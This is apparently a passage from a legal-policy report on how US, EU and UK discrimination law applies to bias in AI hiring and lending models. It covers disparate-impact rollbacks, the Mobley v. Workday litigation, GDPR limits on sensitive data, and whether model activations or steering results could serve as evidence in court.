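The Americans with Disabilities Act covers people with an impairment that substantially limits a major life activity, people with a record of one, and people whom an employer regards as having one. It sets no minimum duration for an actual impairment, so whether it covers the pneumonia patient depends on how badly the illness limited her. A feature described as "gap due to illness" would therefore group protected and unprotected people together, in proportions that vary by country.

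The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 counts diseases in an applicant's relatives as genetic information. If a hiring model penalizes "cared for my mother, who has Huntington's disease" because of the disease, the employer may be breaking this law even though the applicant is healthy. The employer could answer that the model penalized a year away from work. The act rules out disparate-impact claims and doesn't cover lenders or life insurers.

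#### Parents at work and at home

The Fair Housing Act covers race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, as the US housing department notes in a proposed rule (HUD, 2026). Familial status means living with a child under 18, being pregnant or being about to gain custody of a child. Title VII doesn't cover familial status, so an employer that rejects mothers and fathers equally isn't directly discriminating under it, though a landlord who does the same is breaking the Fair Housing Act.

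A unit like CLIP's parenthood neuron would therefore be an immediate legal concern in tenant-screening software. In hiring software, an auditor would have to check whether mothers fare worse than fathers, which is what happened to Ida Phillips.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and income from public assistance, but not parenthood or disability. Mortgages also fall under the Fair Housing Act, so a mortgage lender can't refuse someone for having children. A car lender may ask how many dependents an applicant has, but regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbid assumptions about who is likely to have children.

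EU law protects some carers from discrimination based on the disability of the person they care for. In 2008 the Court of Justice ruled for Sharon Coleman, a British legal secretary who said her employer had treated her worse because her son was disabled. In 2025 the court extended this protection to indirect discrimination in the case of an Italian worker who needed fixed hours to look after a disabled child. Both cases concerned parents of disabled children, and it is not yet clear how far the rulings protect someone who cares for an elderly parent. Illinois employment law covers such carers, because since January 2025 it has prohibited discrimination based on "family responsibilities", which means providing personal care to a family member.

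#### Religion and diet

The bank in the earlier example could see monthly donations to a mosque. If it refused customers for being Muslim, it would break US credit law. The EU's religion directive applies only to work, so a European customer would have to rely on national law or argue that the bank was discriminating by ethnic origin, which EU law also forbids in services.

Groceries are a less direct clue. A model might lower the scores of people who buy halal meat because it infers they are Muslim. In Great Britain and France, such a customer could complain even if the inference was wrong. If the model instead lowers the scores of anyone who shops at small butchers, the rule is neutral on its face, so a Muslim customer would have to claim indirect discrimination. Such claims are rare in the US. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional*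 (2026) notes that the disparate-impact rules for employment cover religion but that people seldom use them in religion cases.

Legal protection also varies between diets. A British employment tribunal decided in 2020 that ethical veganism is a protected belief, a few months after another tribunal decided that one man's vegetarianism was not. A single feature for "avoids meat" could fire for Hindus, ethical vegans and people watching their cholesterol, but only the first two groups could complain under the Equality Act about being penalized for their beliefs.

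#### Accents and postcodes

France made place of residence a protected attribute in 2014, after years of complaints that employers discarded applications from certain suburbs. Elsewhere, a postcode matters legally only if it is a proxy for a protected attribute, and two rulings of the EU Court of Justice show how close the link has to be.

An electricity company in the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa mounted its meters six to seven meters up in a mostly Roma district, too high for anyone to read, but at about 1.7 meters in other districts. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that this could be ethnic discrimination, and that a shopkeeper in the district could sue even though she was not Roma herself. Two years later, it ruled on a Danish lender's practice of asking for extra proof of identity from customers born outside the EU and a few neighboring countries. A Danish citizen born in Bosnia,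 who wanted a car loan, lost his case because being born outside those countries doesn't place anyone in a particular ethnic group.

A model's feature for a district could resemble either case. To find out which, an auditor would have to look at who lives there.

Accents raise the same problem. A Scottish court held in 2001 that the English and the Scots have different national origins, so a Scottish accent can signal a protected ground in Great Britain. A Liverpool accent can't, unless it also signals some other protected ground. In the US, guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) issued in 1980 extend national origin to a group's linguistic characteristics. The EEOC now plans to rescind them, according to *EEOC Advances Employer-Friendly Regulatory Agenda Under New Majority* (Today's General Counsel), although Title VII's ban on national-origin discrimination would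 remain. An Appalachian accent isn't tied to a foreign nation and gets no federal protection, but Cincinnati, where many Appalachian families settled, lists Appalachian origin in its anti-discrimination ordinance.

### The US retreat from disparate impact

Indirect discrimination claims matter most for attributes that no statute names, because they are often the only way to connect a penalty on carers or residents of certain postcodes to a protected ground. The US government has been trying to end such claims for much of the time since April 2025. The White House's executive order *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025) made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

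#### Employment

The EEOC told its field offices to close every charge based only on disparate impact by September 30, 2025. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the workers who had filed these charges received letters allowing them to sue on their own. One worker, a former Amazon driver who said delivery quotas had effectively denied her bathroom breaks, sued the EEOC for dropping her case.

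In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel declared the EEOC's guidelines on disparate impact unconstitutional. It argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions by race to avoid those results. On its reading, an employer only has to show that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The Justice Department lists aptitude tests, criminal-background checks and SAT scores among the practices that do not violate Title VII merely because results differ by group.

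Even this reading allows claims against arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. A claim against the résumé screener that rewarded applicants for being named Jared and playing lacrosse might qualify. The screener's owner would presumably reply that the model had found that both predicted success, and it is unclear whether a correlation alone would make the practice rational.

The DOJ opinion doesn't amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution*. But the four-fifths rule may lose its main federal backer. The rule comes from guidelines that four agencies adopted in 1978. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the EEOC's interpretive parts of those guidelines, effective January 2027, though no such rule had come out when the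 National Law Review reported this. The EEOC said the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

#### Credit and housing

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulations for US credit law, went further than the EEOC. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records that the bureau's rule of April 22, 2026 removed the "effects test" and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognize disparate-impact liability. The rule took effect on July 21.

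Two lawsuits challenge the rule. Fair-housing and lending groups and two firms that test lending models filed the first in May. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that briefing in that case runs until January 12, 2027. It expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the rule may well survive there, because the credit statute lacks the wording on effects that usually supports such claims. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second in October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from one of the organizations representing them.

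Disparate-impact claims have a stronger legal basis under housing law than under credit law. In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its disparate-impact regulations and leave the matter to the courts, though it does not appear to have finished doing so by December 2026. But the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows these claims, and HUD can't overrule it. If a mortgage model indirectly disadvantages a borrower, the borrower can therefore still sue under that Act. Someone refused a car loan can rely only on a credit statute, and its regulator now says the statute doesn't allow such claims.

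Other agencies have followed. In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organizations that receive federal money. The Transportation Department dropped part of its civil rights rules in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). ABC News reported in July that the Education Department had rescinded its disparate impact rule for schools (*Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

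#### The states

Several states have moved the other way. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 2026, bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating on a protected ground, and from using zip codes as a proxy for one. California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems since October 2025, and they define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected ground. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 for employment, housing, credit and other settings.

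In lending, *September White Paper* (2026), from the lenders' trade association AFSA, lists Illinois and New Jersey as states that have preserved or strengthened disparate impact rules, while a similar effort in Delaware stalled. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general promised to keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

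The federal government has some influence over the states through funding. In March 2026, fifteen states and the District of Columbia sued HUD over guidance that they allege ties funding to limits on enforcing state housing protections broader than the federal ones (*State AGs Sue HUD Over Guidance Narrowing Fair Housing Enforcement*, National Law Review, 2026).

Colorado passed the most ambitious law in 2024, which required reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement drops the requirement for impact assessments (Goodwin, *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, 2026) and focuses on telling people about automated decisions. It should apply from January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

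Colorado's new law is weaker against discrimination, but it has one advantage for people whose characteristics aren't on any list of protected grounds. According to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026), the law defines an adverse outcome as a decision that materially reduces someone's access to an opportunity or service or gives them materially worse terms. The definition doesn't mention protected grounds, so a rejected carer would qualify for the disclosures like anyone else.

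### Closed and open lists

Title VII has a closed list of protected attributes. A court can interpret "sex" or "national origin" broadly, but it can't add parenthood. The EU directives and the Equality Act work the same way.

An open list of protected attributes gives examples and leaves room for others. Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids discrimination on "any ground such as" sex, race, genetic features, language, religion, property, disability and others. Article 14 of the European Convention on Human Rights ends its list with "other status". The European Court of Human Rights has read those words to include being HIV-positive and living in a particular place.

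A discrimination claim can fail even when an open list covers the attribute. In the 2010 case about place of residence, British pensioners living abroad complained that their state pensions, unlike those of pensioners in the UK, did not rise with inflation. The court agreed that residence was a status but held that the two groups weren't in comparable situations. It also accepts reasons for treating people differently by residence that it would never accept for race.

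Both lists mainly bind governments, which is the more serious limit. The Charter applies to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law, and Article 14 applies only where another Convention right is involved. In 2014, the Court of Justice ruled on the case of a childminder whom a Danish municipality had dismissed, allegedly for being obese. It held that EU law contains no general ban on workplace discrimination based on obesity, so he could succeed only if his obesity amounted to a disability.

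Spain's 2022 equality law has an open list that binds companies too. It names illness, language and socioeconomic situation, then adds any other personal or social condition or circumstance. An auditor who found that a Spanish hiring model penalised carers could not dismiss the finding on the grounds that carers aren't listed.

### Groups that no statute names

Sandra Wachter, a law professor at Oxford, argued in 2022 that algorithms sort people into groups that discrimination law was not designed for. These include familiar groups, like dog owners, and groups with no name, like people who scroll through a web page at a certain speed. Such groups may not overlap with any protected group, in which case a claim of indirect discrimination fails as well.

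Anti-discrimination law has often protected traits that people can't change. Wachter thinks a group created by a model, such as fast scrollers, can be just as hard to leave, even though nobody is born into it. Its members don't know it exists, it may change with the next version of the model, and it may not correspond to any concept they could recognize. She calls this artificial immutability. Loan applicants can't work on their scrolling habits, as students can study for better grades to get into university, if they don't know that a lender's model has begun to reward certain habits.

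One objection to protecting groups like dog owners is that every selection rule creates a group of people it rejects. If each of these groups could sue for discrimination, courts would end up reviewing every hiring and lending criterion. Another objection is that the existing grounds mostly respond to long histories of exclusion, which dog owners don't have, and adding such groups could make the whole list look trivial. Much of Wachter's complaint also concerns secrecy, which a duty to disclose the criteria would address directly. US lenders must already give rejected applicants specific reasons.

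Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman offered a narrower principle, also in 2022. They argued that an arbitrary rejection by one employer usually wrongs nobody, since the applicant can go elsewhere, but that the same arbitrary rule across a whole market can shut someone out of work. This avoids most of the flood of claims, because the principle depends on how many employers reject the applicant rather than on which group the applicant belongs to. It also suits models better than a longer list of protected grounds would, since many employers may buy the same model. Under this principle, the number of companies using the model is central when an auditor finds an odd feature.

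### People who write informally

Two Gemma models in the black-box search favored loan applications with a formal tone. No statute in the table protects people who write casually. An auditor who finds such a preference, whether from outputs or from a feature, should first check whom it affects. People with dyslexia, people writing in a second language and speakers of African American English may be more likely to write in ways the model treats as informal. If the preference causes any of these groups to be refused loans noticeably more often, the lender may face an indirect discrimination claim in Europe and in some US states, though for a car loan the current federal regulation would not support one.

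The lender would then have to justify the preference, and might have a defense if it has good evidence that formal writers repay more reliably. A lender that never noticed the preference will find it hard to explain why the preference is necessary.

If informal writing is spread evenly across protected groups, the preference is probably lawful almost everywhere, with Spain a possible exception. The lender still has good reason to remove it. The applications in that test were supposed to differ only in tone, so unless tone predicts repayment, the lender is turning away some customers it would otherwise want. Telling applicants to write formally would be cheaper, but it would mostly help those who read the advice or have a chatbot to rewrite their letters. It wouldn't help an applicant with a care year, who can't change that by rewriting a letter.

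## What an internal finding proves and what an auditor may look for

Suppose the loan model from the earlier example has a feature that fires on monthly donations to a mosque, and an auditor finds it. Lenders in the US, Great Britain and France may not discriminate by religion, so the question would be whether the bank treated any customer worse because of religion, and the feature alone is weak evidence of that.

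### Matching the evidence to the claim

To win a direct discrimination claim, a customer must show that the bank treated him worse than a comparable customer and that religion was the reason. An indirect claim depends on whether the bank's rule puts Muslims at a disadvantage and whether the bank can justify the rule.

| What a court would ask | The model encodes religion | Steering changes the decision | A paired test changes the decision |
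|---|---|---|---|
| Did the bank treat this customer worse? | No evidence | Weak evidence, since no real customer has the altered activations | Good evidence, if the test uses his own application |
| Was religion the reason? | It could have been | Good evidence, if the change stays within the natural range | Good evidence for the cue that the auditor changed |
| Do Muslims fare worse as a group? | No evidence | No evidence | Only with data on how common the cue is among Muslims |
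| Can the bank justify the rule? | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

Suppose the bank refused a customer, Karim. The auditor resubmits his application with the mosque donations replaced by equal donations to an animal shelter, and the model approves it. That is close to what a court wants to know. The auditor should still try several other charities, because if Karim's score is near the cutoff, almost any edit might change the decision.

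One advantage of steering is that removing the religion direction also removes whatever the model inferred from Karim's name and his halal butcher, which no single edit does. But the bank's expert would ask what else the direction contains. In the simulated criminal trial, two vectors for race gave very different conviction gaps for the same legal model, and a judge would have no obvious way to choose between them.

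An internal finding might help a claimant more in a European court. Under EU equality law, the claimant only has to establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination, and the company must then prove that there was none. A religion feature together with a careful steering result might be enough for that presumption. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice added that an employer's refusal to disclose any information can count toward it. The case concerned Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer whom a German company had twice rejected without an interview.

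Customers can also ask for an explanation. In 2025 the same court ruled for an Austrian woman who couldn't get a €10-a-month phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that she was entitled to know the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither ruling gives a claimant a right to the model's activations.

### Whether using an internal proxy is direct discrimination

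If the bank's model estimates religion from other data and lowers people's scores because of it, the bank's legal position largely depends on whether a court treats this as direct or indirect discrimination. European law allows very few justifications for direct discrimination on grounds other than age. In the US, the retreat from disparate impact does not affect claims of direct discrimination.

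Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argued in 2022 that lawyers are too quick to classify algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. An English case supports them. Eastleigh's council let people of pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, swim for free. Peter James had to pay at 61, but his wife, also 61, did not. In 1990 the House of Lords held that this was direct sex discrimination, although the council had no wish to disadvantage men. By the same logic, a lender whose model combines names, shops and donations into an estimate of religion has used religion, even if its form never asks for it. Steering would be useful evidence for such a claim because it tests the estimate itself and not just one of the clues.

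US law is less favorable to this argument. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company had allegedly fired a 62-year-old man to stop his pension from vesting. The Supreme Court ruled that years of service are not the same as age, so firing somebody over them isn't necessarily age discrimination. It left open cases where an employer deliberately uses years of service as a stand-in for age. A bank could reply that nobody there knew its model was estimating religion, but that defense would be much weaker once an auditor had told the bank.

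The argument also has a practical weakness because a direction seldom corresponds to only one attribute. The feature for Black identity in the hospital notes also fired on cocaine use and gunshot wounds. If such a loose association were enough to prove direct discrimination, nearly every case of indirect discrimination would count as direct. Courts could prevent this by requiring evidence that the direction tracks religion across many different cues, and that removing it changes the decision for the person who is suing.

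### Claims without unequal outcomes

The mortgage model that Tripathy and Buckmann tested approved White-named and Black-named applicants at almost the same rate, so a claim of indirect discrimination would fail. But direct discrimination concerns individuals. In 12 of the 1,500 pairs, the model approved only the White-named applicant. A real applicant rejected this way could say that he would have received the loan under another name, and the 10 pairs in which the model approved only the Black-named applicant wouldn't help him.

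The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Black state employees had failed a written test for promotion more often than White ones, and the state had then promoted enough of the Black candidates who passed to even out the totals. The court ruled that those who had failed could still sue. The bank's best answer to the 12 pairs would be another experiment that swaps one typically White name for another. If that also changes about 22 decisions in 1,500, the model is unstable near its cutoff and race is probably not the reason.

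A representation that doesn't change any decision is a much weaker basis for a claim. The employees in *Teal* had lost a chance at promotion, whereas nobody loses anything if a model's middle layers distinguish Black from White names but its answer stays the same. EU law doesn't always require an identified victim, however. The Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that an employer discriminates directly by announcing that it won't hire people of a certain ethnic origin, even if no rejected applicant comes forward. But the court reasoned that such statements deter people from applying, and applicants can't be deterred by a feature they can't see.

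### What courts and regulators have relied on

A search up to December 2026 found no ruling, complaint or regulator's guidance that relies on a language model's internal features, probes or steering, but the search was not thorough enough to show that none exists. The closest examples involve explicit rules or a model's inputs.

One is the EEOC's case against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. A rejected applicant exposed the rule when she applied again with a later date of birth and the company offered her an interview. Her two applications were a paired test with a single pair. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. Seyfarth writes that the EEOC had never itself sued over an employer's use of AI, presumably leaving this case out because the software followed a fixed rule.

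In 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest. According to the attorney general, Earnest's model penalized Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at their college. Investigators can find an input like this in a model's documentation, without looking at any activations.

### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known US lawsuit over AI hiring shows how little access claimants can have to a model's internals. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to manage job applications. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and that every employer rejected him. He claims that its screening tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, over 40 or disabled. In May 2025 the court let the age claim go ahead as a collective action, which required him to meet only a "low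 bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

#### Secret bias tests

Much of the dispute since then has been about access to data. The plaintiffs asked for the group membership records that Workday had used to evaluate bias in its models. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and the court accepted this (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Northern District of California, 2025).

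But Workday had tested one of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, for bias. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protects the data, code and results of those tests. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, explains the reasoning. The plaintiffs had argued that privilege covers communications, not facts, and that code written by data scientists is not legal advice. The judge replied that raw data isn't privileged, but that lawyers' choices about which data to compile and how to analyze it can reveal their thinking. Workday's lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice, and the company had not submitted the results to any regulator.

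Workday had also mentioned its bias testing in a public fact sheet. The judge held that this didn't waive the privilege, because Workday had not used the tests in court to argue that its tools are fair. The district judge let the ruling stand in June.

The plaintiffs also failed to get the records of people who applied to Workday's customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* reports that Workday has no legal right to demand these records from the employers, and that some of the employers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The judge did order Workday to hand over its federal filings about its workforce, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

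#### Inferred illness

One allegation in the case is close to what a feature search could test. Jill Hughes, a plaintiff, claims that hiring tools can pick up signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen people out based on "inferred health status". Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the court allowed this allegation in June 2026. The court ruled only that it was within the changes to the complaint already permitted, not that the tools do this. An expert with access to the model could train a probe for illness on invented résumés, remove the direction it finds and see whether the scores change. An expert without access could add a medical leave to some résumés and compare the scores.

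#### The link between the tool and the rejection

Even with a convincing result of that kind, the plaintiffs would have a lot left to prove. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes two November 2026 filings in which Workday asks the court to break up the age group and reject the proposed classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues there is no evidence its AI scored most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim. It also points out that the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on causation.

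Workday adds that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and at nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because most applications anywhere end in rejection or silence. It would be more useful to know whether the gap between older and younger applicants' rejection rates is wider at the 112 employers than at the others.

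The court will hear both motions in March 2027. The plaintiffs may still lose on the law. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused in July to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age, so an appeals court has yet to review it.

### Looking for religion can reveal it

Missing data on age weakened the plaintiffs' case against Workday. In Europe, an auditor who wants data on religion or health also faces a legal obstacle. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) forbids processing personal data that reveals ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies.

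This protection extends to facts that somebody could infer. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required the heads of publicly funded organizations to declare their interests online, including their partner's name. The Court of Justice ruled that the name was sensitive data because one can deduce a person's sexual orientation from it. In 2024 it ruled that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data, even though the buyer may be ordering for someone else.

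On this reading, an account history that shows donations to a mosque is probably sensitive data before any audit begins. An auditor who runs the religion feature on real customers and stores the results creates a new list of people who are probably Muslim, some of them wrongly included. Finding the feature would also support a complaint that the bank has been processing religious data all along, because its model computes the same activations whenever it processes an application. It is unclear how a court would treat activations.

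Much of an audit can avoid the problem, because reading feature descriptions, steering a model on invented applications and running paired tests on fictional people do not involve any real person's beliefs. Article 9 also does not cover some attributes, such as caring for a parent, though a letter about a mother's dementia contains health data about her. But a search for attributes nobody has thought of works best on real documents, since invented ones contain only details that occurred to their author.

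#### The exception for bias detection

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this exception with a broader one in a new Article 4a. It has been in force since July 27, 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. The exception now also covers companies that use high-risk systems, and providers and users of other AI systems and models. A bank can therefore rely on it for a model it bought from somebody else.

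A company may use sensitive data to correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would be inadequate. It must limit access to the sensitive data, protect it with measures such as pseudonyms, and delete it once the company has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. It must also record why it needed the data.

Two of these conditions cause problems for an open-ended search. A company that suspects religious discrimination can explain why it needs data on religion, but one that doesn't know what it will find will have a harder time showing strict necessity, though it could argue that the text covers "possible biases". The company must also prevent "other parties" from accessing the data. Read literally, this excludes an outside auditor, even one who works on the company's premises, an arrangement Casper and colleagues suggested. The company might hire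 an auditor to process the data on its behalf, but it is unclear from the article whether such an auditor counts as another party.

In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked for the exception to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reported. The final text keeps the "strictly necessary" standard, but the digital rights group EDRi still objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the Omnibus weakens or complicates the safeguards on sensitive data.

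For now, the law permits this but does not require it. The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and testing data for possible biases, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus moved the deadlines for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the duty, which concerns data sets and does not mention activations. The duty covers biases likely to harm fundamental rights as well as discrimination that EU law prohibits, so it may extend to the open list of grounds in the EU Charter, and therefore to attributes such as caring for a parent.

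### Audits that the law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known law that requires bias audits. Since 2023, employers in the city have had to get an independent audit of automated hiring tools every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two. The required audit leaves out age, disability, religion and parenthood, and the law sets no minimum ratio. For the invented hiring model that penalized carers, the audit would report a ratio of 0.90 between women and men but would not compare carers with other applicants.

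The penalties are up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). But the city has enforced the law weakly, and the state comptroller criticized it for this in December 2025.

Other rules cover more attributes or allow more access, but not for hiring and lending models:

| Rule | What the audit covers | Access to the model's internals |
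|---|---|---|
| New York City, hiring tools | Sex, race and ethnicity | None required |
| EU AI Act, hiring and credit scoring (from 2027) | Possible biases in the data, which the provider checks itself | No outside auditor required |
| EU AI Act, medical devices that need outside certification (from August 2028) | The act's requirements, including the duty to examine data for bias | The trained model and its parameters, as a last resort |
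| EU Digital Services Act, largest online platforms | The platform's duties, including assessing risks to fundamental rights | All relevant data, with no specific mention of activations |

The rule for medical devices comes closest to allowing a white-box audit. With an X-ray model's parameters, its certifier could run the model, record its activations and repeat the tests for race and sex. But the certifier can demand the parameters only after other reasonable ways of checking the model have failed. A bank's credit model gets no such outside check, although a hidden religion feature might matter most in lending.

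Six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, agreeing to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. Reuters reported in December that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due in January 2027. It is not yet clear whether the auditors will look for discrimination or examine the models' activations.

### Reasons not to look

A developer that searches its model for unlisted attributes may create evidence against itself. An internal document with the line "donates to a mosque, lowers approval" would be valuable to a customer's lawyer. If the company keeps using the model after reading it, it can no longer say it didn't know. In US employment cases, a jury can award punitive damages for intentional discrimination if the employer acted with malice or reckless indifference to people's rights, and ignoring such a document could look like both.

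A developer that never searches its model's internal features for discrimination has no findings to hand over. Not knowing about indirect discrimination is no defense against a claim, but it makes the claim much harder to prove.

Fixing the problem can also seem risky. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled for firefighters in New Haven after the city threw out the results of a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well enough. Removing a religion direction from a model before it judges future applicants is probably safer, because the change applies to everyone and takes away no result anyone has already earned.

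The Workday ruling lets companies search in private. Houston Harbaugh advises them to have lawyers choose the data from the start and to keep these tests separate from those they run for regulators. A company that uses good results to defend itself risks having to disclose the data behind them. Privacy may encourage some searches that would not otherwise happen, but the people affected won't learn the results, and nobody outside can check whether the company fixed what it found. It also gives companies a reason to resist mandatory audits, since tests done for a regulator are harder to keep secret.

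Under California's employment regulations, evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination case. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims, Mills reports.

### Proposed remedies

Under US credit law, a lender that voluntarily tests its own compliance can keep the results out of a lawsuit if it corrects any likely violation it finds. This privilege covers only tests that produce information the lender couldn't get from its existing loan files. A paired test on invented applications would probably qualify, while a feature search on past applications might not, because its results come from those files. Congress could extend the privilege to such searches. Applicants whom the model had already harmed would then lose useful evidence, so a fair version would also require the lender to reconsider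 their applications.

In 2023, Emily Black, Pauline Kim and colleagues argued instead that companies using algorithms for lending, housing and hiring should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory versions. A company could then break the law by not searching. But the company would have to measure discrimination against particular groups, so the duty would do little for carers or anyone else outside those groups.

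To address the shortage of data, Michael Veale and Reuben Binns suggested in 2017 that a trusted third party could hold people's sensitive data and test models for companies that shouldn't see it. Article 4a now makes this difficult in the EU for any company that relies on the exception, because it bars other parties from accessing the data. The Dutch student-finance audit avoided the problem by using group totals from the national statistics office.
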